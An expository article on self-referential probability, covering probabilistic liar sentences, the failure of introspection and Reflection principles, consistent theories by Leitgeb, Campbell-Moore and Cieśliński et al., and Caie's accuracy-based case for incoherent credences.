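# Self-referential probability: credences about one's own credences

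## What is self-referential probability, and why does it lead to contradictions?

Self-referential probability is the study of probability functions that apply to sentences about those same probabilities. An example is the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2". A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that the sentence is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Such sentences are closely related to the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", and the philosophers and logicians who study them borrow many of their tools from work on the liar. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, encountered such sentences while studying how a reasoning system could trust itself.

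Self-referential sentences matter because adding them to the language makes some principles of rationality contradict the ordinary laws of probability. Two such principles are that a rational person knows how confident she is and that she should defer to an expert's probabilities. Both seem harmless when applied only to subjects like rain and coin tosses.

### Credences about credences

Probabilism is the thesis that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. Mathematicians usually attach probabilities to events, meaning sets of possible outcomes. Logicians often attach them to sentences, and Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives the axioms in that form: every logical truth has probability 1, no sentence has a negative probability, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate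 probabilities. It follows that P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. An agent who is also certain of the axioms of arithmetic will give the same probability to any two sentences that she can prove equivalent in arithmetic. (This last bit looks like a technicality, but the trouble comes in through it.)

One reason to assign probabilities here to sentences rather than events is that we can't assign a probability to an event without already knowing which possible outcomes belong to it. For a sentence about its own probability, working out which possible outcomes make it true is a large part of the problem.

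The axioms allow φ to be about probability itself. Writing on such higher-order probabilities in 1988, Haim Gaifman borrowed an example from the New Yorker in which a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and adds that there is a 70% chance that by later this evening the chance of rain will be 80%. Brian Skyrms had argued in 1980 that probabilities of one's own probabilities are worth having. They let one describe an agent who is unsure how confident she is. Even the objection that they are trivial, because everybody knows her own credences perfectly, is a claim about credences in credences, so stating it requires a language that has them.

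### Hierarchy, operator, predicate

One way to build such a language follows Alfred Tarski's solution to the liar paradox. It uses a series of languages. The first has no word for probability, the second can describe the probabilities of sentences in the first, the third can do the same for the second, and so on. No sentence can then be about its own probability. The drawback is that ordinary speech has one notion of credence that applies to everything a person can think about, while this approach needs an endless series of separate notions (credence-1, credence-2 and so on).

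Much of the existing work on logics of probability uses an operator instead. Like "not", the operator "the probability is at least r that" goes in front of any sentence to form a new sentence, to which it can be applied again. This allows a single notion of probability to be nested to any depth without self-reference. But an operator attaches only to particular sentences, so it cannot easily express generalisations about them. Campbell-Moore's examples are "all tautologies have probability 1" and the claim that one person, Artemisa, is certain that another, Chris, has some credence strictly between 0 and 1. An infinite list of axioms, one per tautology, can replace the first, but no such list can replace the second, because it is a claim that some sentence exists without specifying which one.

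A theory of probability can state its own first axiom in a single sentence if it treats "has probability at least r" as a predicate, like "is prime". Predicates apply to objects, so each sentence gets a code number, as in Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, and the predicate applies to these numbers. The axiom then becomes an ordinary statement about numbers: for every x, if x is the code of a provable sentence, x has probability 1.

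A language with enough arithmetic already allows self-reference. By the diagonal lemma, for any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to "this sentence has F". To construct it, let D(v) be the formula "putting the number v into the formula with code v yields a sentence that has F", and let d be the code of this formula. Then D(d) is true exactly if the sentence that results from putting d into the formula with code d has F. That sentence is D(d) itself, so D(d) is true exactly if D(d) has F.

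Let F be "has probability below 1/2", and the lemma delivers the probabilistic liar, π:

π is true if and only if P(π) < 1/2.

The equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic. Nobody stipulated it, and an agent who is certain of arithmetic has no option of doubting it.

### Alice and the handstand

The same structure also arises without coding. Campbell-Moore adapts a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems unsure of herself. Alice cannot fake being unsure, so she gets the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2, and she knows this.

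Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes a companion case. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can spoil your handstand, and that your chance of success will equal your credence that you will succeed. Campbell-Moore's version uses a threshold, so that you succeed if and only if your credence in success is at least 1/2. Confidence in the handstand therefore supports itself, unlike Alice's confidence, which undermines itself.

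Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational Alice would not believe the equivalence between her promotion and her low credence in it. If she believed it, she would be regarding herself as an "anti-expert", someone whose opinions on a matter are reliably wrong. Even if they are right about Alice, their advice does not carry over to π, because there the equivalence is a fact of arithmetic. If a theory has to cover agents who are anti-experts about π anyway, it might as well cover Alice too.

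### The contradiction

Unlike the liar sentence, π does not produce a contradiction by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains that the liar leads to contradiction with little more than the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. If the liar is true, then it is untrue, and if it is untrue, then it is true. By contrast, if someone's credence in π happens to be 0.3, then π is true and her credence is somewhat inaccurate. If her credence is 0.8, π is false. Neither case is contradictory, but a problem arises when she notices what her credence is.

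Introspection is the principle that an agent is certain of what her credences are. It has a positive half (if P(φ) ≥ r, then she is certain that P(φ) ≥ r) and a negative half (if P(φ) < r, then she is certain that P(φ) < r). There are two possible cases for π.

- Suppose P(π) ≥ 1/2. By positive introspection she is certain that P(π) ≥ 1/2. That is provably equivalent to not-π, so she is certain of not-π, and P(π) = 0. But 0 is not at least 1/2.
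- Suppose P(π) < 1/2. By negative introspection she is certain that P(π) < 1/2. That is provably equivalent to π, so P(π) = 1. But 1 is not below 1/2.

So no credence in π is possible. The argument uses probabilism, both halves of introspection, and her equal credence in π and "P(π) < 1/2", which follows from her certainty that the two are equivalent.

The contradiction arises even if the agent is not certain of her own credences, and real people are rarely certain of anything about their own minds. Let π be a sentence that is true exactly when her credence in it, P(π), is below 1/2. In a version due to the philosopher Michael Caie, she need only give more than 1/2 credence to the truth about whether P(π) is at least 1/2. If P(π) is at least 1/2, then π is false, so she gives not-π more than 1/2, which means P(π) is below 1/2. The other case fails in the same way.

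The same reasoning produces no contradiction in the handstand case. An introspective agent ends up certain that she will succeed if her credence in success is at least 1/2, and certain that she will fail if it is lower, and she is right in both cases. But the principles permit both answers and give her no way to choose between them.

### Half of introspection at a time

An obvious repair is to keep only positive introspection. This rules out the first case in the argument above but not the second, in which P(π) is below 1/2, π is true, and the agent is not certain of π. The second case is consistent as a description of one agent's credence in π.

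Self-referential probability leads to a contradiction when positive introspection is part of the theory the agent herself reasons with. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, start with basic probability axioms and necessitation, the rule that whatever the theory proves has probability 1. They then add positive introspection, the axiom that if P(φ) = 1, the agent is certain that P(φ) = 1. They consider a sentence λ equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1". If P(λ) = 1, then by introspection the agent is certain that P(λ) = 1, which is equivalent to not-λ. She would then be certain of both λ and not-λ, which the probability axioms rule out, so the theory proves that P(λ) is not 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory also proves λ, and necessitation gives P(λ) = 1, a contradiction.

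The last step applies necessitation to something derived from the introspection axiom, and the derivation fails without that step. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that their result leaves room for an agent who in fact has positive introspection about every sentence, as long as the principle is not among the axioms whose consequences all get probability 1. Negative introspection also leads to a contradiction as an axiom. If P(λ) < 1, then the agent is certain of that, and hence certain of λ, which contradicts the assumption. The theory therefore proves P(λ) = 1, which is equivalent to not-λ, and by necessitation not-λ must have probability 1 too.

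### Deferring to oneself and to others

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle now called Reflection, which he restates and defends in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). Under this principle, your credence in A, given that your credence in A at a later time will be x, should be x. If you are sure that you will have some precise credence at that later time, your present credence should therefore be the average of the ones you might have then, weighted by how likely you think each is. Gaifman's forecaster, if her figures are credences, satisfies this only if the chance averages about 13% across the remaining 30% of possibilities, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.13 is about 0.6.

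When the later time is the present, the principle takes its synchronic form: P(φ | P(φ) = a) = a, whenever "P(φ) = a" has positive probability. This looks like a truism, and many philosophers have treated it as a law. Van Fraassen ties it to Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "it will rain and I do not believe that it will rain". Someone who obeys the synchronic form cannot be confident both that φ is true and that she has little confidence in φ.

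Cieśliński and colleagues refute it as an axiom in a few lines, again with λ, which is equivalent to "P(λ) < 1".

1. Suppose "P(λ) = 1" has positive probability. Then Reflection gives P(λ | P(λ) = 1) = 1. Replacing λ by its equivalent, the probability that P(λ) < 1, given that P(λ) = 1, would be 1. It is plainly 0.
2. So "P(λ) = 1" has probability 0. It is equivalent to not-λ, so P(not-λ) = 0 and P(λ) = 1.
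3. The theory has now proved that P(λ) = 1. By necessitation "P(λ) = 1" has probability 1, against step 2.

They add that the original principle about the future has the same problem, because when no new evidence arrives and the agent has no reason to change her mind, her future credences are the same as her present ones. It is less clear how much this damages van Fraassen's position, because he anticipated a problem of this kind. He warns in his notes that semantic paradoxes threaten the principle if one applies it without restriction, and he guards against them by limiting his agent's opinions to a fixed set of propositions. The proof counts against the view that Reflection holds for every sentence the agent can formulate.

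Deference to another person can be impossible to satisfy even without necessitation. Campbell-Moore considers an agent who defers to an expert, B. Her credence in φ is at least 1/2 conditional on B's being at least 1/2, and below 1/2 conditional on B's being below 1/2. Let φ be a sentence equivalent to "B's credence in this sentence is below 1/2". If she gives φ positive credence, her credence in φ conditional on φ is 1. But φ is equivalent to B's credence in it being below 1/2, so deference requires that conditional credence to be below 1/2. If she gives φ zero credence, her credence in φ conditional on its being false is 0, but deference requires at least 1/2 because φ is false exactly when B's credence in it is at least 1/2.

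B could also be objective chance, as in David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which one should match one's credences to the known chances. This failure is fairly easy to explain, since anyone who learns that B's credence in the sentence is below 1/2 thereby learns that the sentence is true, and would be silly to follow B. The same advice is harder to assess when B is oneself.

### Schechter's paradox

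These principles may demand too much. *Rational Reflection* (Christensen 2010) examines one on which your credence in A, conditional on the rational credence in A being r, should be r. Many philosophers, including Christensen, have rejected it. Elga objects that learning what your credence ought to have been a moment ago gives you new information, which may bear on A and move your credence away from r.

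Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, keeps only the case where r is 0. Elga's objection does not apply to this weaker principle, because conditioning on something you gave positive credence cannot raise a credence of 0. In standard probability theory, the principle means that the conjunction "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" has rational credence 0. Giving the conjunction a higher credence would mean giving A some credence while accepting that it deserves none.

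Now let L be equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". By the principle, the conjunction of L with "the rational credence in L is 0" has credence 0. Since the second conjunct is equivalent to L, the whole conjunction is too, so L also has credence 0. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, and a sentence with a proof should not have credence 0.

The argument does not use excluded middle, reasoning by cases or reductio, which are usually blamed for the liar paradox. The only logical rules it uses are simple ones for "and". The step most open to doubt is the last, which treats a proof that relies on the reflection principle as a reason for positive credence. Schechter replies that defenders of such principles regard them as something like conceptual truths. Schechter also argues that the step can be weakened to assume only that it is rational to give the relevant instance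 of the principle *some* credence, and that whatever follows from a claim with positive credence also has positive credence. These assumptions are much weaker than necessitation and hard to reject.

### Ways out

The bluntest response is to restrict the language to a hierarchy or an operator, so that it cannot express π. This loses the generalisations that motivated the predicate, and the contradiction returns if Alice's situation is added to an operator language as an assumption. Grammar also does not show which sentences to exclude. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate, Smith, who remarks while campaigning that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. This is an ordinary jibe unless Smith wins, in which case it refers to itself.

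Weakening introspection has other support. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that people can be grossly ignorant of their own beliefs without being exposed to sure loss, meaning a set of bets that lose money however things turn out. Introspection can also be weakened less drastically. Campbell-Moore reformulates the principle with a truth predicate, and Paul Christiano and his co-authors at MIRI keep an approximate form of it. But neither Campbell-Moore's result about deference nor Schechter's paradox uses introspection, so anyone who weakens it must still give up or restrict some principles of deference.

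One can also weaken the logic, for instance by letting some sentences have a range of probabilities, or none. The drawback, as Schechter notes, is that some apparently meaningful sentences then have no rational credence. Accepting the contradiction about L works less well, because a related argument, modelled on Curry's paradox, would make it rational to be certain of every claim.

The remaining assumption is probabilism. The two cases for π used only two parts of it: equal credence in provably equivalent sentences, and the rule that P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ). An introspective agent who drops the negation rule can give π a credence of 1/2 or more while being certain that π is false. Caie argues that rationality sometimes requires incoherent credences.

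## How can a consistent theory of such probabilities be built?

Logicians have several consistent theories of truth for languages that contain their own truth predicate. Theories of type-free probability apply a single notion of probability to every sentence of the language, and most of them adapt one of these theories of truth. Ordinary probability and full introspection contradict each other in such a language, so every theory has to drop or weaken some assumption.

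### Frequencies in place of truth values

Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent classical theory can make every sentence φ equivalent to "φ is true", because the liar sentence is a counterexample. Leitgeb (2008) proposed a weaker principle, Probabilistic Convention T, under which a rational agent should give φ and "φ is true" the same credence. Her credence in the liar must then be 1/2. The liar is equivalent to "the liar is not true", so its probability is one minus the probability that it is true, and the convention makes these two probabilities equal.

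Leitgeb showed that the convention is consistent if probabilities only have to be finitely additive. Finite additivity is the sum rule for finitely many incompatible sentences, and countable additivity extends it to infinite lists. The proof draws on the revision theory of truth. One starts with a guess about which sentences are true, for instance that none are, and works out which sentences hold on that guess. Those sentences become the next guess, and the process repeats. The liar holds at stage 0, fails at stage 1, holds at stage 2, and keeps alternating. Its probability is the long-run fraction of stages at which it holds, which is again 1/2.

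For some sentences the fraction never converges. For example, if a sentence changes its truth value only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, its fraction swings between about 1/4 and 3/4 forever. Leitgeb handles these sentences with a Banach limit, a generalised limit that exists for every such sequence and stays the same when the sequence shifts by one place. The convention follows from this invariance, because "φ is true" holds at a stage exactly when φ held at the stage before.

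In 2012 Leitgeb added a symbol for probability and presented two axiomatic theories that cover sentences about their own probabilities. Campbell-Moore describes the model behind this work, in which a sentence's probability at each stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which it held. If the probabilistic liar π, "the probability of π is below 1/2", starts with probability 0, it behaves as follows.

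| Stage | Probability of π | Does π hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1/2 | no |
| 3 | 1/3 | yes |
| 4 | 1/2 | no |
| 5 | 2/5 | yes |
| 6 | 1/2 | no |
| 7 | 3/7 | yes |

The probability of π approaches 1/2, so 1/2 is its value at stage ω, the first stage after all the finite ones. But 1/2 is not below 1/2, so π is false there. Introspection also fails, because the probability of π is at least 1/2, but the statement that it is at least 1/2 is equivalent to not-π and has probability only 1/2.

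A sentence that Vann McGee devised in 1985 causes a different problem. Consider the list "γ is true", "it is true that γ is true", and so on, with one more "true" each time, and let γ be equivalent to "something on this list fails". If no sentence starts out as true, then γ holds at every finite stage. At stage 5, for example, the first five items on the list hold and the sixth fails. Each item holds from some stage onward, so in the limit each has probability 1, and so does γ. Countable additivity therefore fails, because the probability that some item fails is 1, while the probability that one of the first n fails is 0 for every n. The sentences with probability 1 are also ω-inconsistent, meaning that they include every instance of a generalisation along with the claim that the generalisation has an exception.

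### Beyond the finite stages

The finite stages also give the wrong result for some harmless sentences. One example is "however many times one adds 'it is true that' to '0 = 0', the result is true". If no sentence starts out as true, this sentence is false at every finite stage, because only finitely many of those results count as true at each stage. Its probability at stage ω can therefore be 0, although it is obviously correct.

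Campbell-Moore continues the sequence through ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on without end. Limit stages such as ω are the hard part, because no stage comes immediately before them. Under her rule, a property should hold at a limit stage if it held from some point on, ignoring finite stretches just after earlier limits. The rule covers only properties that carry over to limits. These include "the probability of φ is at most 1/2" but not "the probability of φ is below 1", because the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4... are all below 1 but approach 1.

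At every limit stage the probabilities then obey finite additivity and Probabilistic Convention T, and the logic remains classical throughout. However, no stage is final. The count of frequencies restarts after each limit, so π fails at ω, holds at ω+1, fails at ω+2, and keeps alternating. Infinitely many interpretations satisfy the rule at each limit, and the proof that at least one exists uses the axiom of choice, so nobody could carry out the construction.

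These probabilities are also a poor model of anyone's credences. If a coin in fact lands heads, "the coin lands heads" is true at every stage and has probability 1 from stage 1 on. Campbell-Moore therefore calls these probabilities "semantic" and outlines a second version that takes its probabilities from possible worlds and can represent what an agent believes.

Leitgeb had asked how to define frequencies over the longer sequences. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) defines them using finite samples of stages from anywhere in the sequence. A sentence gets probability r if, for any margin of error, however small, its frequency is within that margin of r in "enough" samples. The paper defines "enough" using an ultrafilter, which, for any collection of samples, counts either that collection or its complement as enough. A second version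 allows infinitesimal probabilities and so obtains a strong form of infinite additivity.

The results depend on the choice of ultrafilter. If it favours samples made up of long unbroken runs of stages, Probabilistic Convention T holds (up to an infinitesimal in the second version), and a sentence whose truth value keeps repeating the pattern true, true, false gets probability 2/3. One can also require either that only sentences that never hold get probability 0 or that early stages do not count, but not both. The language has a truth predicate but no symbol for probability, so it does not contain the sentence π. Campbell-Moore and colleagues deny that their probabilities are degrees of belief, though they suggest that an agent's credences should perhaps be weighted averages of them.

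### Leaving some sentences open

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth avoids the endless alternation by leaving some sentences without a truth value. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) extends this theory to probability. She starts with a set of possible worlds. Each world fixes the ordinary facts and has a probability measure over all the worlds, which represents how likely an agent in that world thinks each of them is.

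In her example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world she is certain that the ball is yellow, and in the other two she gives 1/2 to blue and 1/2 to red. The construction then settles sentences in stages:

1. Sentences about balls and numbers get their truth values from the facts. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the other two.
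2. Sentences about the probabilities of those sentences come next. "The probability of blue is at least 1/2" is true in the blue and red worlds and false in the yellow one.
3. After that come sentences about those probabilities, such as "it is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2", and so on upward.

"The probability of φ is at least r" becomes true at a world once the worlds where φ is true have a measure of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is false have a measure above 1 − r. Suppose φ is true in one world, false in a second and still open in a third, each with measure 1/3. Then "at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" stays open. Once a sentence is true or false at a world, it stays that way at every later stage, so the process reaches a fixed point, where another stage settles nothing new.

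π becomes true only if worlds where it is already false have a measure above 1/2, and it becomes false only if worlds where it is already true have a measure of at least 1/2. There are no worlds of either kind at the start, so neither condition is ever met, and π never becomes true or false in any world. The theory therefore gives π no exact probability, only the range from 0 to 1. Sentences whose truth depends on ordinary facts keep exact probabilities.

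The last step turns this into a classical theory by treating every open claim of the form "the probability is at least r" as not holding. Then "the probability of π is at least 1/2" does not hold, and neither does "the probability of π is below 1/2", which the theory defines as "the probability of not-π is above 1/2". π is therefore false as worded here, but it would be true if it were worded "the probability of π is *not at least* 1/2".

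One drawback is that the theory also leaves "π or not π" open. Although this is a logical truth, the theory places its probability only somewhere between 0 and 1, which violates the first axiom of probability. In return, Campbell-Moore gets a form of countable additivity suited to ranges whenever the measures on the worlds are countably additive. Leitgeb's construction cannot have this property. She also gives a complete set of axioms, but the completeness proof needs a rule that no finite reasoner could apply, because it infers "every number has F" from infinitely many premises, one for each number.

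### Introspection with a truth predicate

In this setting, introspection becomes consistent if its condition is restated in terms of truth. Under the old principle, if the probability of φ is at least r, the agent is certain that it is. The new principle changes the condition to "if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least r" and keeps the conclusion. The negative half changes in the same way. Both halves hold at a fixed point if, in every world, the agent is certain that her measure is the one she actually has there.

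Either "P(π) ≥ 1/2" or its negation must hold, and the contradiction about π came from applying introspection to whichever does. Introspection now applies only to statements that are true according to the theory's truth predicate. Neither of these is, so the principle doesn't apply to them. Campbell-Moore borrows the motivation from Johannes Stern, who argues that the truth predicate, rather than principles about necessity, should be used to move between a sentence and a claim about that sentence.

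This repair is principled, but it leaves the agent with less self-knowledge than the word "introspection" suggests. The restated principle does not apply to the very sentences that caused the problem. In the finished theory, she does not give π a probability of at least 1/2, yet she is not certain that she doesn't.

### Sets of credences

In her thesis Campbell-Moore also develops a variant that keeps ordinary probability functions but lets an agent have several at once. For an agent with credences p, Θ(p) gives the probability of each sentence, given that her credences are p. If the agent has no uncertainty about ordinary facts and her credence in π is below 1/2, π is true and Θ(p) gives it 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, Θ(p) gives it 0. No single p therefore equals Θ(p). But if the agent has a set of functions, some giving π 0 and the others 1, applying Θ to every member can return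 the same set. Campbell-Moore calls such a set a stable state.

Alice's promotion works the same way. The handstand, which succeeds if and only if your credence in success is at least 1/2, has three stable states: 0 alone, 1 alone, and both together. If a sentence is true outright in worlds with a total probability of 0.1 and behaves like π in the rest, its values are 0.1 and 1. Each function in a stable state satisfies the ordinary axioms, so they all assign probability 1 to "π or not π".

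Philosophers who favour imprecise probabilities represent a state of belief as a set of probability functions. They usually argue that exact credences are psychologically unrealistic or that the evidence is often too thin to support them. Campbell-Moore offers the new argument that sets can be stable where single functions cannot. Many defenders of imprecision also want the sets to be convex, so that a set containing 0 and 1 for π would contain every value in between. She advises against this because none of the possible credences leads to the value 1/2 for π.

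Her general proof that stable states exist does not guarantee a non-empty one. The empty set is trivially stable, and for an agent with no ordinary uncertainty it is the only stable set once every sentence of the language is considered. McGee's γ, with "has probability 1" in place of "is true", shows why. In a non-empty stable set, every function comes from another in the set, and so on back without end. A function gives probability 1 to exactly the sentences that hold under the function it came from, so γ holds under a function exactly if it fails under some function further back. If γ fails somewhere, it must hold under every function further back, which is impossible because each of those cases requires another failure still further back. If γ fails nowhere, it holds nowhere either, which is also impossible. The pair of 0 and 1 works for π alone, but the argument for imprecise credences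 therefore needs a modified construction to cover the whole language.

Campbell-Moore also reports an objection from Jack Spencer and leaves it open. If the agent's state of mind is the whole set, an introspective agent should be able to recognise this. A language that can describe such sets would then bring back the conflict with introspection.

### Axioms without a model in mind

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, the published version of the paper that refuted introspection and van Fraassen's Reflection as axioms, work in the opposite direction. They write down principles for credence and then ask what follows. Their basic system is RKf, short for "Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite". It contains a theory of the rational numbers, including arithmetic, and adds these principles:

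- Every probability is a number from 0 to 1, and no sentence has two.
- A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it is true.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ), and is at least as great as P(φ) and P(ψ).
- P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ).
- Necessitation: if the system proves φ, it may conclude that P(φ) = 1.

Leitgeb's 2012 systems had a weaker version of the last rule, which covered only what the background theory proves without the principles of probability. Cieśliński and colleagues leave out the converse principle, that whatever has probability 1 is true, because it produces a contradiction when combined with necessitation. They do not consider this a loss, since a rational person can be certain of something false.

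The second system, RKσ, uses the real numbers and adds countable additivity, which means that the probability that some number has F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of 0, 1, ..., n has F. This addition makes the system ω-inconsistent, again because of McGee's sentence. The sentence γ is now equivalent to "at least one statement on this list is false", where the list is "P(γ) = 1", "the probability that P(γ) = 1 is 1", and so on.

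1. Suppose γ is false. Then everything on the list holds. The first item gives P(γ) = 1.
2. Each later item states that the one before it has probability 1, so every item has probability 1.
3. By countable additivity, the claim that they *all* hold has probability 1 too. This claim is equivalent to not-γ, so P(not-γ) = 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. So RKσ proves γ. By repeated necessitation it also proves the first item on the list, the second, the third, and every other.

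RKσ thus proves each item while also proving that one of them fails. It is still consistent, because any single proof uses necessitation only finitely many times and there are models for any fixed number of uses. It also proves no false mathematics. But no interpretation in which the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on makes all its theorems true, and Cieśliński and colleagues consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency". They recall that Bruno de Finetti, among others, had long ago doubted countable additivity for credences.

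RKf avoids the problem because it lacks the infinite step from 2 to 3. The proof that RKf is ω-consistent runs a revision sequence through the finite stages, collects the sentences that hold at every stage from some point on, and extends this collection until it contains every sentence or its negation. Assigning probability 1 to the sentences in the extended collection and 0 to the rest makes all of RKf's theorems true. RKf is also conservative, meaning that it proves no mathematical statement that its theory of the rationals could not already prove. The ω-consistency proof also shows how weakly RKf constrains credences. Since π alternates, the extended collection can include either π or not-π, so RKf is compatible with a credence of 0 in π and with a credence of 1.

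By necessitation, RKf can prove, for each of its theorems separately, that the theorem has probability 1. But neither RKf nor any consistent extension of it can prove the general statement "everything this system proves has probability 1". Every such system proves that "0 = 1" has probability 0. If it also proved the general statement, it could prove that "0 = 1" is not among its theorems, and therefore that it is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. This limit applies even though a statement with probability 1 need not be true.

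Positive and negative introspection are both inconsistent with RKf as axioms, but Cieśliński and colleagues show that a related principle is consistent with it: if an agent is certain that she is certain of φ, then she is certain of φ.

### The price of each theory

RKf seems the safest setting for studying other principles of rational credence, because it keeps classical logic and the finite laws of probability and has a model in ordinary arithmetic. However, it gives up countable additivity and nearly all introspection, and it gives an agent almost no guidance about π. The revision theory gives π a credence of 1/2 at its first limit stage, but only by treating probability as a frequency, and the revision then continues past that stage. The Kripke-style theory keeps countable additivity and a form of introspection, but makes some logical truths less than certain. If the theory of sets could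 be repaired, it would make every logical truth certain but still not single out one credence in π. Consistency alone therefore does not settle what to believe about π.

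## What should a rational agent believe when her credence changes the truth?

Accuracy is one standard that could settle what to believe about π. Philosophers already use accuracy to argue for probabilism, but Michael Caie has used the same argument against it.

### The accuracy argument and Caie's objection

In 1998 James Joyce published an argument that rational credences are coherent (they obey the probability axioms). Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Whatever the weather, one credence is 0.4 from the truth and the other 0.6, so her inaccuracy by the Brier score (the sum of the squared distances) is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have an inaccuracy of 0.5 either way. They dominate hers, meaning that they are more accurate in every possible world. On the Brier score and many other measures, every incoherent set of credences has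 a coherent alternative that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. If it is irrational to hold dominated credences, then rational credences are coherent.

In 2013 Caie objected that this comparison goes wrong when the agent's own credences determine what is true. For example, credences of 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. The coherent pair 1/4 and 3/4 dominates them, as the middle columns show.

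| Credences in π and not-π | Inaccuracy if π is true | Inaccuracy if π is false | Inaccuracy of an agent who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

But an agent who switched from the first pair to the second would lower her credence in π below 1/2, which would make π true and raise her inaccuracy from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie concludes that she should judge credences only by how inaccurate they would be if she held them.

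By this criterion, the best credences are 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π. A credence in π of 1/2 or more makes π false, and a lower one makes it true, so every credence in π is at least 1/2 away from π's truth value. A credence of exactly 1/2 achieves that minimum and adds 1/4 to the inaccuracy score. Since π is then false, certainty in not-π adds nothing. A coherent agent's credence in not-π is always as inaccurate as her credence in π, so her lowest possible score is 1/2. Caie's criterion therefore requires incoherence, and in this case an introspective agent can comply with it.

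### Bets and frequencies

Caie raises parallel objections to two other arguments for probabilism. In the Dutch book argument, an agent who treats incoherent credences as fair prices will accept bets that together are sure to lose money. With π, she faces a sure loss whatever her credence. If it is 0.6, she will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if π is true, and lose her 60p because π is false. If it is 0.3, she will sell that bet for 30p and then owe £1 because π is true. Caie suggests that she should minimise her loss. Incoherent credences of 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π cost her 50p on π and nothing on not-π, while coherent credences of 1/2 in each cost her 50p on either bet.

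This result depends on taking the bets one at a time. Campbell-Moore also considers an agent who buys both bets as a package. With credences of 1/2 and 1, she pays £1.50 for a package certain to return £1, whereas a coherent agent pays £1 and breaks even. No credences minimise the loss both on each single bet and on the package, so the betting version supports incoherence less strongly than the Brier calculation does.

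Van Fraassen's argument uses calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Someone who gives each card in a pack credence 1/4 of being a diamond is calibrated, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds. A credence in a single claim passes the test if adding enough similar claims could produce a match. Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains Caie's 2014 objection that no such additions could produce a match for a sentence like π. Each similar claim is true if the agent's credence in it is below 1/2 and false otherwise. If she gives them all credence 0.3, they are all true, and if she gives them all 0.8, they are all false. Van Fraassen's principle would therefore make any credence in the sentence irrational. Caie replies that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. A defender of calibration should instead ask the agent to come as close to the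 frequencies as she can, and sometimes the closest credences are incoherent.

Mahtani suggests judging credences by their content, without asking who holds them. Consider the sentence "S does not believe this sentence". S cannot believe it truly and, if coherent, cannot believe its negation truly either. But both are consistent, and it seems harsh to call S irrational over them. Caie answered in the comments that this move would rescue all three arguments for probabilism, but that he doesn't see what would justify it. If accuracy matters because it is a goal, then credences should be judged by how accurate they would be if the agent held them. He thinks Moore's paradox supports him. "It is raining and I do not believe it" may well be true, but believing it is still irrational, apparently because the person it refers to cannot believe it truly.

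### The price of Caie's criterion

In a 2015 reply to Caie and in her thesis, Campbell-Moore applies his criterion to other sentences, with strange results.

- Let δ be true if and only if its probability lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes δ false and has an inaccuracy of 1/16. No credence from 0 to 1 gets below 1/4, so the best credence is negative.
- Let δ be true if and only if its probability is at most 1/2. The best credence is 1/2, which makes δ true. If she gives equivalent sentences equal credence, the agent is then only 1/2 confident that her credence is at most 1/2, so introspection fails.
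- The best credence in π is 1/2, but the best credence in "π or 0 = 1" is 0, although anyone can see that the two are equivalent. (Campbell-Moore credits this example to Benja Fallenstein.)
- Let δ be true if and only if either its probability is at most 0.5, or its probability is at most 0.6 and that of not-δ is at least 0.2. The Brier score favours credences of 0.6 in δ and 0.2 in not-δ, with an inaccuracy of 0.2, over 0.5 and 0, with 0.25. Adding up plain distances instead of squared ones reverses the order, at 0.6 against 0.5.

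She also proves that if the language is expressive enough, then for any pair of credences close enough to the truth values of a sentence and its negation, there is a sentence for which Caie's criterion requires exactly that pair. So the criterion cannot replace probabilism with a slightly looser law that covers every case.

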